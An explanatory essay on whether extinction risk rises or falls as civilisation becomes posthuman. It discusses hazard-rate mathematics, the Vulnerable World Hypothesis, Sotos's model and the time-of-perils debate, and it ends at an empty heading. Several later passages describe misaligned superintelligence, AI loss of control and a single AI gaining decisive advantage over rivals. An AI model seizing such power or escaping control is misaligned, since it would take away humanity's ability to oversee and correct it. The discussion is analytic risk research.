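# Whether extinction risk keeps rising as civilisation becomes posthuman, and whether a posthuman civilisation can return to human conditions

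## What is meant by posthumanity, rising risk and return to human conditions

In the study of humanity's long-term future, posthumanity is a level of technological or economic development at which the conditions of life differ radically from anything people have known. Writers on the subject ask whether humanity will reach that level, whether it will die out before or after doing so, and whether a posthuman civilisation could return to human conditions.

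Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Bostrom also claims that, over the very long run, the cumulative probabilities of extinction and of posthumanity only increase, and that a posthuman civilisation might later return to a human condition, which an extinct one cannot do. Some of this is true by definition and some is conjecture about the world, but the phrase "rising risk" does not distinguish the two.

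### Four families of futures

Bostrom drew his futures as lines on a chart, with time along the bottom and technological development up the side. A band across the chart represents the human condition, which covers every level of technology and economy between prehuman life and posthumanity. In the recurrent collapse scenario, global civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds without leaving the band. In the plateau scenario, development levels off within the band, either close to today's level or some way above it. In the posthumanity scenario, development rises above the band, either slowly or in the abrupt jump that some writers call a singularity.

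He doubted that civilisation would stay in the band for long. An endless cycle of collapse needs a cause that is always strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation that arises but never strong enough to kill the species. The collapses historians study give little guidance, since all were local and other societies carried on.

Extinction here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. It is the end of humanity and its descendants with no continuation, because Bostrom's extinction family covers only dying out. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear by gradually becoming a different species, but that would not be extinction in this sense.

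An existential catastrophe ("existential disaster" in Bostrom's paper) is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. Bostrom's example of the second kind is a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that people live under but can never overthrow. A nuclear war that wrecked civilisation but left survivors able to rebuild would not count, because for Bostrom an existential catastrophe allows no recovery. This will matter for the idea of return.

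### The six criteria

A civilisation is in a posthuman condition, on the definition that Bostrom gives, if at least one of the following holds:

- its population exceeds 1 trillion persons;
- life expectancy exceeds 500 years;
- a large fraction of its people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum;
- most people, most of the time, have near-complete control over what their senses take in;
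- psychological suffering has become rare;
- some other change has occurred that is as large or as profound as one of these.

Nothing on the list requires thinking machines. Bostrom also points out that, unlike some other accounts of posthumanity, his does not require anyone to modify human nature directly. Medicine alone could in principle meet the 500-year criterion, although world life expectancy is now roughly 73 years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates that a person whose risk of death stayed at the rate for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, about 0.05 to 0.08% a year, could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A constant death rate of 0.2% a year, nearly three times as high, would be enough for 500. In the 2026 paper, superintelligent AI develops the medicine, but the criterion concerns only how long people live, whoever develops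 it.

Machines are one of several routes to posthumanity. Bostrom thinks uploading, or scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind as software, would almost certainly produce a posthuman condition, because it would affect population, lifespan and control of sensory input together. A civilisation of uploads would also be postbiological, meaning that its development would no longer depend mainly on biological evolution or biological bodies. Postbiological is a much narrower category than posthuman, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

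Bostrom concedes that the definition is vague and arbitrary, and the sixth item is the loosest. He considers a world that tries to permanently halt technology through mass surveillance or mind control, and suggests that these measures might change human life so deeply that the result would itself count as posthuman. The term therefore does not imply praise, since a posthuman civilisation could be a dreadful place.

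### What Bostrom says about the longer term

Bostrom writes that the cumulative probability of extinction "increases monotonically over time" because "if humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct". He adds in a note that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth afterwards, but its fate would not be part of humanity's future. He also raises the possibility that the next few centuries are a critical phase, after which civilisation could last for an extremely long time, and gives several reasons for thinking so, including better foresight and the settlement of other planets.

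He makes a parallel statement about the cumulative probability of becoming posthuman, with the exception that a posthuman civilisation may revert to human conditions. He suggests that the yearly chance of reverting may decline, for much the same reasons as the yearly risk of extinction. He words both suggestions cautiously, writing that "one might argue" that the danger of extinction will shrink and "one might maintain" that reversion will become rarer.

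He says in the paper that human activity now creates the greatest extinction risks, and that the worst of this century's come from technologies still to be developed. He does not say that a posthuman civilisation faces a higher risk of extinction each year than a human one. His claims about the sources of present danger leave open how the risk changes at levels of technology that no one has reached, and the lines of argument he lists are all reasons to expect that risk to fall.

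### Hazard rate and cumulative probability

The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The cumulative probability is the probability that the catastrophe has happened at least once by a given date, so it cannot fall as the date gets later.

Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t and S(t) for the chance that humanity has survived until then, starting from S(0) = 1. In each short interval humanity loses a fraction of whatever chance of survival it had left, and h sets the size of that fraction. So S shrinks at the rate h × S, and solving that equation gives S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds). The cumulative probability of extinction, F, is whatever remains:

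F(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

A probability cannot be negative, so neither can h, and the integral can only grow or stay the same. F therefore never falls, whether h rises, stays level or drops almost to zero. Bostrom's sentence about extinction would be equally true of a civilisation that grew safer every year and of one that grew less safe, so it is not evidence for either.

F also need not approach 1, because the integral can settle at a finite value as time goes on. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build an economic model on the same formula and state that long-run survival is possible if and only if this integral, the area under the hazard curve, is finite. They call the area "cumulative risk", but it is not a probability and can exceed 1. An area of 0.2 leaves an 82% chance of survival, an area of 1 leaves 37%, and an infinite area leaves none. Their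 hazard covers existential catastrophe of human origin, whereas Bostrom's sentence is about extinction from any cause.

Suppose one civilisation faces a 10% risk of extinction in its first century and the risk halves every century after that, while another faces a constant 1% risk per century.

| Centuries elapsed | Chance of survival, risk starts at 10% and halves | Chance of survival, risk constant at 1% |
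|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 90.4% |
| 21 | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| 100 | 81.3% | 36.6% |

The civilisation with the halving risk starts out in more danger but has about an 81% chance of surviving for ever. The other civilisation has the higher cumulative chance of survival for the first two thousand years, but this falls below 81% after 21 centuries and to about 37% after 100, and its eventual extinction is certain. The civilisation with the halving risk has the lower risk in each century from the fifth onward, when its risk falls to about 0.6%. Its cumulative chance of survival takes another sixteen centuries to overtake the other's because it includes the high risk of the early centuries.

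A falling hazard does not by itself make indefinite survival possible. If the risk were 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, always 10% divided by the number of the century, it would fall towards zero but extinction would still be certain eventually, because the sum of the risks grows without limit. This would happen very slowly, with the chance of survival about 59% after 100 centuries and still about 24% after a million. Bostrom uses the same mathematics to dismiss endless cycles of collapse. If each cycle has some chance of leading to posthumanity or extinction, the pattern must eventually end unless that chance shrinks to zero fast enough.

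Published estimates of extinction risk are mostly cumulative probabilities, which give little information about whether the risk rises or falls over time. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom cites, put the chance that humanity will fail to survive the next five centuries at 30%. That total could come from a constant risk of about 7% per century, from a risk of 25% in the first century and 1.7% in each of the next four, or from a risk that starts near zero and climbs. Bostrom earlier said it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no time limit, so this figure can't be converted into a yearly rate.

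### Three meanings of "rising risk"

The claim that extinction risk is rising can mean three things. It can mean that the cumulative probability of extinction is rising, which is true of any civilisation that faces any danger at all. It can mean that the hazard rate is rising over time, so that people alive next century will face more danger per year than people alive now, which may be true or false. Or it can mean that the hazard rate is higher at higher levels of technology, which can be true even while the hazard rate stays constant over time, because technology may not be advancing.

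Whether extinction risk is rising depends on how it is measured. Suppose a civilisation stops developing at a level of technology where its chance of extinction is 1% per century, and that the next level would have brought 2%. Its cumulative risk rises over time, while its hazard rate, the chance of extinction per century, stays constant. As a function of technology, however, the hazard rate increases.

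Economists who model the problem tend to start from technology or wealth and derive the path of risk over time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the extinction hazard depends only on the level of technology, and they leave open whether it rises or falls as technology advances. One version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount of hazard every year. In another version, the hazard rises with consumption but levels off at a fixed maximum. This ceiling greatly affects the risk in any given century, but it doesn't prevent eventual extinction. As long as consumption keeps growing, the hazard in both versions never falls, so cumulative hazard grows without limit and extinction is a matter of time. The modellers chose these assumptions to see what follows from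 them, so they are not evidence of how the hazard actually behaves.

The dispute about posthumanity is mainly over whether risk rises in the third sense at levels of technology far above today's. If the hazard keeps rising with technology through the human range and into the posthuman range, and development does not stop, then risk also rises in the second sense. Bostrom's statement about cumulative probability does not support a rise in either of these senses.

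Technology can create two kinds of risk. State risk is the risk that a civilisation runs for as long as it stays at a given level of technology, and transition risk is the risk that it runs once, when it introduces a new technology. A world in which many people can engineer pathogens is exposed every year that this remains so, whereas the first test of a device with unknown effects is dangerous only when it happens. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calls transition risk "step risk" and counts it per unit of capability gained, while counting state risk per month spent at a level of capability. If technology stopped advancing, new transition risk would therefore end, but state risk would continue. If all the danger were transition risk, a civilisation that stopped developing would be safe from its own inventions, and the constant 1% in the example above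 would have to come from another source, such as asteroids.

### Being posthuman and having been posthuman

Bostrom's second monotonic claim concerns the probability that humanity has become posthuman at least once by a given date. Like F, this probability cannot fall as the date moves later, because no later event can undo the fact that something has happened. The probability that humanity is posthuman *at* a given date can fall, since a civilisation may stop being posthuman by reverting or dying out. For extinction, the corresponding probabilities are always equal, because extinction is permanent.

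The chance that a civilisation has ever been posthuman can be much higher than the chance that it is posthuman at a given time. Suppose, for illustration, that a human civilisation has a 2% chance per century of becoming posthuman, a posthuman one has a 1% chance per century of reverting, and neither can go extinct. After 100 centuries, the chance that the civilisation has been posthuman at some point is about 87%, but the chance that it is posthuman at that moment is only about 63%. Over time, the first figure approaches 100% and the second settles at two-thirds. If there is also a small constant risk of extinction, the chance of being posthuman at a given date eventually falls towards zero, while the chance of having been posthuman levels off below 100%, because some civilisations die out before becoming posthuman.

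The yearly chance of reversion is also a hazard rate, counted only while a civilisation is posthuman. Bostrom suggests that this rate may decline, but if it declined slowly, every surviving posthuman civilisation would still eventually return to human conditions. Only a fast enough decline would give some of them a chance of never returning.

Reversion here means the return of a posthuman civilisation to the human condition, whether by collapse or by choice. Bostrom mentions reverting but does not say how it would happen. Reversion differs from recurrent collapse, in which civilisation never leaves the human condition. It might well be an existential catastrophe if it permanently prevented people from becoming posthuman again. Otherwise it would be a setback, however terrible.

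Since meeting any one of the six criteria makes a civilisation posthuman, it returns to human conditions only when it meets none of them. A civilisation of 2 trillion people who live for 600 years could lose its medicine, see lifespans drop to 80, and still be posthuman because of its population. One that qualified by population alone would revert if it shrank from 1.1 trillion to 900 billion, even if daily life hardly changed. Cases like the second count as returns only because of where Bostrom set his thresholds. The returns worth debating are those in which a civilisation loses most of what made life posthuman.

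A civilisation that chooses to stop using its technology may count as human by one of Bostrom's descriptions and posthuman by another. Bostrom defines technology as useful information that people can pass on, and he notes that having a capability does not mean using it. Imagine a people who know how to live for 600 years but decline the treatment and die at 90, and who meet none of the other criteria on his list. By the list, they have returned to the human condition. But Bostrom also describes the posthuman condition as a *level* of technological or economic development, and by that description they may never have left it, because they still have the knowledge and their grandchildren could use it again. The list is the firmer test, because one can check its items against how people actually live. By that test, a civilisation could return to human conditions without losing any of its technology.

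## The view that technology makes extinction steadily more likely

The main reason to think extinction risk rises with technology is that technology puts destructive power within reach of more people. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that a kilotonne of explosive energy would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity, and that the American B83 bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne. If a future weapon needed no scarce material, thousands or millions of people might be able to make one.

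The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to produce weapons with which a small group could do damage that once took a state. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction needed rare materials, secret information or large facilities, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. Unlike bombs, the products of these technologies could also copy themselves. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

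The cosmologist Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button" of a doomsday machine, so that one person's mistake could kill everyone. In a book of the same year, quoted in the South China Morning Post, he gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Those odds are for civilisation, so they are not an estimate of extinction risk. Crispin Tickell, who reviewed the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, had more faith in people's good sense once they recognised the problems.

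Rees also doubted that technology would ever reach the doomsday stage. Long before then, he wrote, millions of people would be able to cause disasters as bad as the worst terrorist attacks, and fear of further disasters might make society regress. He compared a world of universal doomsday weapons to a very high house of cards, which would collapse before anyone could finish building it.

Rees later bet on a milder version of his fear. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, he predicted in 2017 that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties within six months, in a single event starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. After Covid-19 emerged, the two men agreed that Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory. They settled the bet by the rules of the forecasting site Metaculus, and Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*,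 reports that he won but accepts that this does not establish where the virus came from. Either way, one bet over a few years is poor evidence about whether extinction risk rises over centuries.

New knowledge can also reveal dangers that nobody suspected. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. But once they knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could set the ground alight, and the fire would spread wherever there was sand. Nielsen argues that an equally simple way to destroy the Earth could exist without having happened by chance, because chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. People who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones. His example shows how a danger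 could stay hidden, but it gives no reason to think that the Earth has one.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known statement of the worry, and is more limited than Joy's or Rees's. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy.

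His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not rid the world of glass, metal and batteries, and they could not keep the method secret for long because other physicists would rediscover it. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

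The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that will very probably devastate civilisation, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people today.

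He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** States or other powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. The Cold War would have been like this if each side could have destroyed the other's missiles before they were launched.
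- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people cause a disaster by using it. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react.

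The spread of destructive power is the problem only in Type 1, which is a state risk. Type 2a can arise between two superpowers without any such spread, and Type 0 is a transition risk.

### A dangerous level is different from a steady rise

Bostrom's hypothesis would be true if the urn held just one black ball, with almost no danger before it was drawn and none afterwards for the survivors. Even if every draw had the same small chance of being black, the danger per invention would stay constant, and the danger per year would rise only if people invented things faster.

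A vulnerability can also close if cheap protection against the weapon arrives, or if technology declines until nobody can build it. The world might also leave the semi-anarchic condition in time to pass the dangerous level safely, which is why Bostrom writes that the hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He sees a continuum of positions between the two.

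The devastation in the hypothesis can also fall far short of extinction. Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. He mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but sets it aside because the weaker one is enough for his argument about policy. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think extinction very unlikely.

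*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that if AI systems become more capable and people give them more access, society will end up in a "state of vulnerability" in which misalignment or a malfunction could lead to loss of control. Only a small minority of the pathways it maps avoid this outcome for as long as the system is in service. Here too, society remains exposed after crossing a threshold, but the yearly danger need not keep growing.

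### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, quantified the risk that arises when many actors can each end civilisation. His model assumes that E actors each have the means to do so, and that each independently has the same probability P of using it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The first use ends civilisation.

The chance that one actor does nothing in a given year is 1 − P. The chance that all E of them do nothing is (1 − P)^E, so the chance that civilisation survives y years is

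C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting C(y) to one half gives the median lifetime, ln(0.5) / (E ln(1 − P)). For small P, this is very close to 0.69 / (EP), and the hazard rate is about EP per year. The hazard rate stays constant if E and P do.

| Actors (E) | Yearly probability for each (P) | Time until the risk reaches 1% | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 | 15 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 690 years |
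| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 5 weeks | 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10 years | 690 years |

If the number of actors grows a hundredfold, each must become a hundred times less likely to act for the danger to stay the same. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, and fears that biotechnology will raise it enormously. He found that about 1.5 million people wrote scientific articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and almost 180,000 of them wrote at least five. He also imagines a future in which a million hospital workers design viruses to treat cancer. But these are counts of people with relevant skills, most of whom could not engineer a dangerous organism, let alone end civilisation. He has no data for P, so he tries out different values.

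Sotos finds that a civilisation's median lifetime is much shorter if E, the number of actors, grows. If the median is 600 years when E is constant, the hazard is about 0.12% a year. When E instead grows by 1% a year from its starting value E₀, the total number of actor-years after y years is E₀(e^(0.01y) − 1) / 0.01. The chance of survival falls to one half when this total reaches 600 × E₀, as it does after 600 years with constant E. So e^(0.01y) must equal 7, and y is 100 × ln 7, or about 195 years (Sotos gives roughly 190). By then there are seven times as many actors, and the hazard has risen to about 0.8% a year.

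Such growth soon matters more than the starting level of danger. If P were ten times lower, the median would be 6,000 years with constant E, but only about 410 with 1% growth. Sotos warns, though, that exponential growth gives absurd results over long periods. At 1% growth, an E of 10,000 actors would exceed the world's present population in less than 1,400 years.

The model was partly meant to explain why astronomers see no other civilisations. If the median civilisation lasts 700 years, only about one in 10²⁴ would remain after 80 median lifetimes, or 56,000 years. But seeing none would be equally unsurprising if intelligent life hardly ever arose, so it is weak evidence that technology causes extinction.

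### What the model assumes

In Sotos's model, a civilisation ends when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space. He says the model could use extinction instead, but fewer actors would then count towards E, because killing everyone is harder than causing a collapse. An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, shows how large the difference can be. It starts with ten billion people, growing by 2% a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Extinction takes 8,000 years on average. The population would crash at first, with a thousand attacks a year, but a smaller population contains fewer attackers. At about 300,000 people, there would be one attack roughly every 35 years, which is about how long 2% growth takes to replace the people killed. Civilisation as we know it would therefore end thousands of years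 before the species did.

The same wars, ideologies or periods of calm affect many actors at once, so they do not act independently and their attacks tend to cluster. For a given average number of attacks, this clustering makes a century without any more likely. If a single attack is enough to end civilisation, assuming independence tends to overstate the risk.

Sotos also treats P as fixed and known, and argues that letting it vary around an average would only shorten the median lifetime. That is right if the actors differ from one another, because one person who is sure to act is enough. But uncertainty about a level of danger that all the actors share lengthens the median lifetime. Suppose the true hazard is equally likely to be zero or twice the rate that gives a median of 600 years. The chance of surviving 600 years is then 62.5% instead of 50%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years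 is about 50% instead of about 1 in 100,000. Since nobody knows P, there is little reason to trust the model's tiny long-run chances of survival.

Sotos's model also leaves out any learning from near misses, although a failed or limited attack might lead people to screen laboratory staff or restrict equipment. Bostrom expects that if nuclear weapons were easy to make, the public would support extreme security measures after losing a few cities. He is less hopeful about dangers that come without such warnings, and he notes that decades of openly acknowledged nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament.

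Reducing the number of potential attackers may also help less than the model suggests. In the model, halving E doubles the median lifetime, but Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Sotos assumes a technology that one person can use to end civilisation and calculates how long civilisation lasts, while Bostrom asks whether a new technology of unknown power would bring devastation at all. Such a technology might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, and over most of that range, halving the number of attackers would not change whether there were enough of them to cause devastation.

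### Whether defence can keep up

Sotos counts in E only those actors who could get past existing defences, so his model does allow for defence. Keeping E constant, however, assumes that better defences never reduce the number of such actors. He is pessimistic about defence for several reasons. Each kind of attack may need its own defence, and if there were a million kinds and each defence took a year to develop, civilisation would be exposed for a million years. A cure is also of little use unless people can detect the disease and test, manufacture and distribute the cure, perhaps in billions of doses, before the infection takes hold. Some attacks may be impossible to defend against.

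Joy thought defences could be as dangerous as the weapons. He feared that a proposed shield of tiny machines, meant to protect the biosphere from hostile replicators, might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two more reasons for pessimism: defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and threats of retaliation hardly deter suicidal attackers.

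The million-year figure, however, depends on the assumptions that defenders deal with one attack at a time and that no defence works against more than one. Better air filters would help against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, and Bostrom lists them among the technologies worth promoting. He recommends slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, and he suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others.

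The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn analogy itself. He argues that inventors do not draw at random, and that researchers could map possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them alone. Bostrom partly allows for this by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. But a map drawn with today's knowledge would miss dangers that depend on undiscovered science, like fire on Nielsen's planet. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong to call a technology impossible, but he admits that this doesn't show that the mapping can be done.

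If defence always lagged behind attack by the same amount, E would stay above zero but the danger would not rise. It would rise only if attackers increased their lead, and neither Joy nor Sotos shows that they will.

### The dangers of global policing

Bostrom concludes that protecting the world against most vulnerabilities would require both policing that can stop almost any individual from preparing mass destruction and global governance that can restrain states. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

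Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government could fall permanently under a bad ideology. The policing might therefore reduce the risk of extinction only by raising the risk of a different existential catastrophe, permanent tyranny. He replies that states could build the system in advance without using its full powers, and could require several independent parties to approve its use. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times may be less dangerous than one begun in a panic, since a new vulnerability might leave only hours or days to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests protecting privacy by using AI monitors whose memories are wiped afterwards. Bostrom does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

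Ćirković argues that oppression could also enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade the Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. The novel illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how common it is. In Sotos's terms, policing would lower E, the number of potential attackers, but resentment would raise P, the probability that each one acts. A system that stopped nine out of ten potential attackers would not reduce the risk if the remaining ones became ten times more likely to act.

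### What a rise without limit would require

A posthuman civilisation of a trillion people would have more than a hundred times as many potential attackers as today's world, if everyone had access to the same weapons. Sotos would also count any machine intelligences that controlled such weapons. But once everyone can use a given technology, the number of potential attackers grows only as fast as the population. The hazard can rise without limit only if the population does too, or if people keep discovering new means of destruction faster than defences make the old ones harmless. Economic models in which the hazard rises with consumption leave out who would use the weapons and how.

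For the hazard to keep rising, P must also fall more slowly than the number of actors grows. If the number of actors doubled every century and each became half as likely to act, the hazard would stay constant. Estimates of P based on human violence may be a poor guide, since one of Bostrom's criteria for posthumanity is that psychological suffering has become rare, and people who suffer less may be less inclined to destroy.

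This view also assumes that a single disaster could still reach everyone. Sotos treats settlements on different planets as separate civilisations, each with its own E and P, because one attack would be unlikely to destroy them all.

Finally, this view assumes that technology keeps advancing despite the damage it makes possible. If Rees was right that society is as fragile as a house of cards, smaller attacks would bring it down before anyone could build a doomsday weapon. The hazard of extinction would then stop rising within the human condition, and recurrent collapse would be the more likely outcome.

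## The view that the risk peaks and then falls

Many people who fear this century's technology think existential risk is high now but will fall within a few centuries, after which any survivors will face very little risk for a long time. This view is called the time of perils hypothesis. It fits what Joy and Rees feared about the near future, and conflicts only with the further idea that each new level of technology is more dangerous than the last.

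### Sagan, Parfit and Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from *Pale Blue Dot*, by the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994). He imagined the same history on many planets, in which a species discovers science and quickly gains the power to alter its world. Civilisations that limit what they do "safely pass through the time of perils", and the others die out. Sagan noticed that the technology that first enabled humans to destroy themselves also first enabled them to leave Earth. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had estimated, from the age of the species alone, that humanity would last at least another 12 years and at most 8 million. Sagan thought the near future was more dangerous than such a calculation could show, and the distant future safer for anyone who reached it.

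The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view for more than thirty years. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that humanity, if it acted wisely, would "survive its most dangerous and decisive period". Parfit (2017) added that our descendants or successors "could end these risks by spreading through this galaxy". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) points out that Parfit's books assert the importance of the period without arguing for it. Parfit did give one argument in a 2015 talk, that people on a single planet are exposed to dangers such as a large asteroid.

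Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts numbers on the hypothesis. He dates the period of high risk from the first atomic explosion, when in his view people first became a greater danger to themselves than nature was. His best guess is that the risk of existential catastrophe was about 1 in 100 in the twentieth century and is about 1 in 6 in this one. These estimates are personal judgements, and they cover permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. Ord blames a widening gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. Like the pessimists, he expects the risk to rise with each century if the gap keeps widening, but he thinks people will probably change course.

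Ord also argues that such a high level of risk cannot last. At 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving five centuries is about 40%, and the chance of surviving ten is about 16%. He concludes that within a few centuries humanity will either bring the risk down or destroy itself. This is right, but it gives no reason to expect that humanity will bring the risk down. The period of high risk would also be short if the risk never fell, because extinction would end it.

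The philosopher David Thorstad presses this point in *High risk, low reward*. People think existential risk is high today because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will probably be far more destructive, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising. Anyone who expects it to fall must explain how people will soon learn to manage the new dangers. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), called the hypothesis "probably false". The later version concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

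In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom lists three possible explanations for why extinction risk would peak and then fall: superintelligent machines might guide civilisation, people might settle other worlds, or there might be no dangerous inventions left to make. A civilisation that had reached that stage would probably be posthuman by his definition. If he is right, the risk is highest at the end of the human condition and during the transition to a posthuman one.

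### Superintelligent foresight

Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence in every field. Bostrom accepts that creating it will be gravely dangerous, but suggests that a civilisation that survived its creation and the immediate aftermath would have much better prospects, thanks to "superintelligent foresight and planning". This requires somebody to build such a system within a few centuries without causing a catastrophe. The system, or whoever directs it, must aim to protect civilisation and have enough control to do so. Foresight must also be able to prevent the remaining dangers. Better prediction would probably have caught the mistake about lithium in the 1954 hydrogen bomb test, but it would not by itself stop someone with the desire and the means to destroy a city.

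By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but nobody had built superintelligence. Methods for aligning AI systems' goals with human interests and for monitoring the systems were still imperfect, so a safe transition was far from assured.

The transition accounts for much of the peak in Ord's estimate. MacAskill reports that almost two-thirds of Ord's 1 in 6 comes from misaligned superintelligence, meaning machines whose goals conflict with human interests. If a successful transition removed that danger and nothing else changed, the risk would fall from about 17% per century to about 6%. Even at 6%, humanity would have only even odds of lasting another eleven centuries, so superintelligence would have to reduce the other risks as well for humanity to be likely to survive much longer.

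Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a reason to doubt that the risk would fall. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not the system itself escaped control. In Sotos's terms, a perfectly obedient superintelligence that anyone could use would raise E, the number of actors able to end civilisation. A supporter of Bostrom's argument can reply that superintelligence would also be very good at detecting and stopping attacks. But that defence would require enough authority to act everywhere, and it is unclear who or what would hold it.

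### One superintelligent agent or several

One possible reason for the risk to fall is that a single superintelligent agent would be in charge. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over all rivals, and that its goals would then determine how humanity's future resources are used. Such an agent would have no rival to fight and could prevent anyone else from building a doomsday weapon, but everything would depend on its one set of goals.

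Whether several superintelligent agents would be safer than one depends on how many dangerous ones it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, independently of the others. With one agent, the risk of disaster is 5%. With five, the risk rises to about 23% if one dangerous agent is enough to destroy civilisation. It falls to about 1 in 3 million if the safe agents can always restrain the dangerous ones, so that disaster requires all five to be dangerous.

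The dispute about attack and defence therefore applies to AI agents too, since extra agents add danger if attack is easier and safety if defence is easier. It is also doubtful that the agents' flaws are independent, because developers who use similar methods and data may build the same flaw into every system. If all five agents always shared their flaws, the risk would be 5% in both cases, and having several agents would neither raise nor lower it.

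Permanent control by one agent could also make extinction very unlikely without making the future good. MacAskill describes a "value lock-in", in which whoever holds power when a certain technology arrives can impose their values on the rest of history. If those values were terrible, the lock-in would itself be an existential catastrophe, even though the yearly risk of extinction might then fall almost to zero.

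### Whether people could become wise enough

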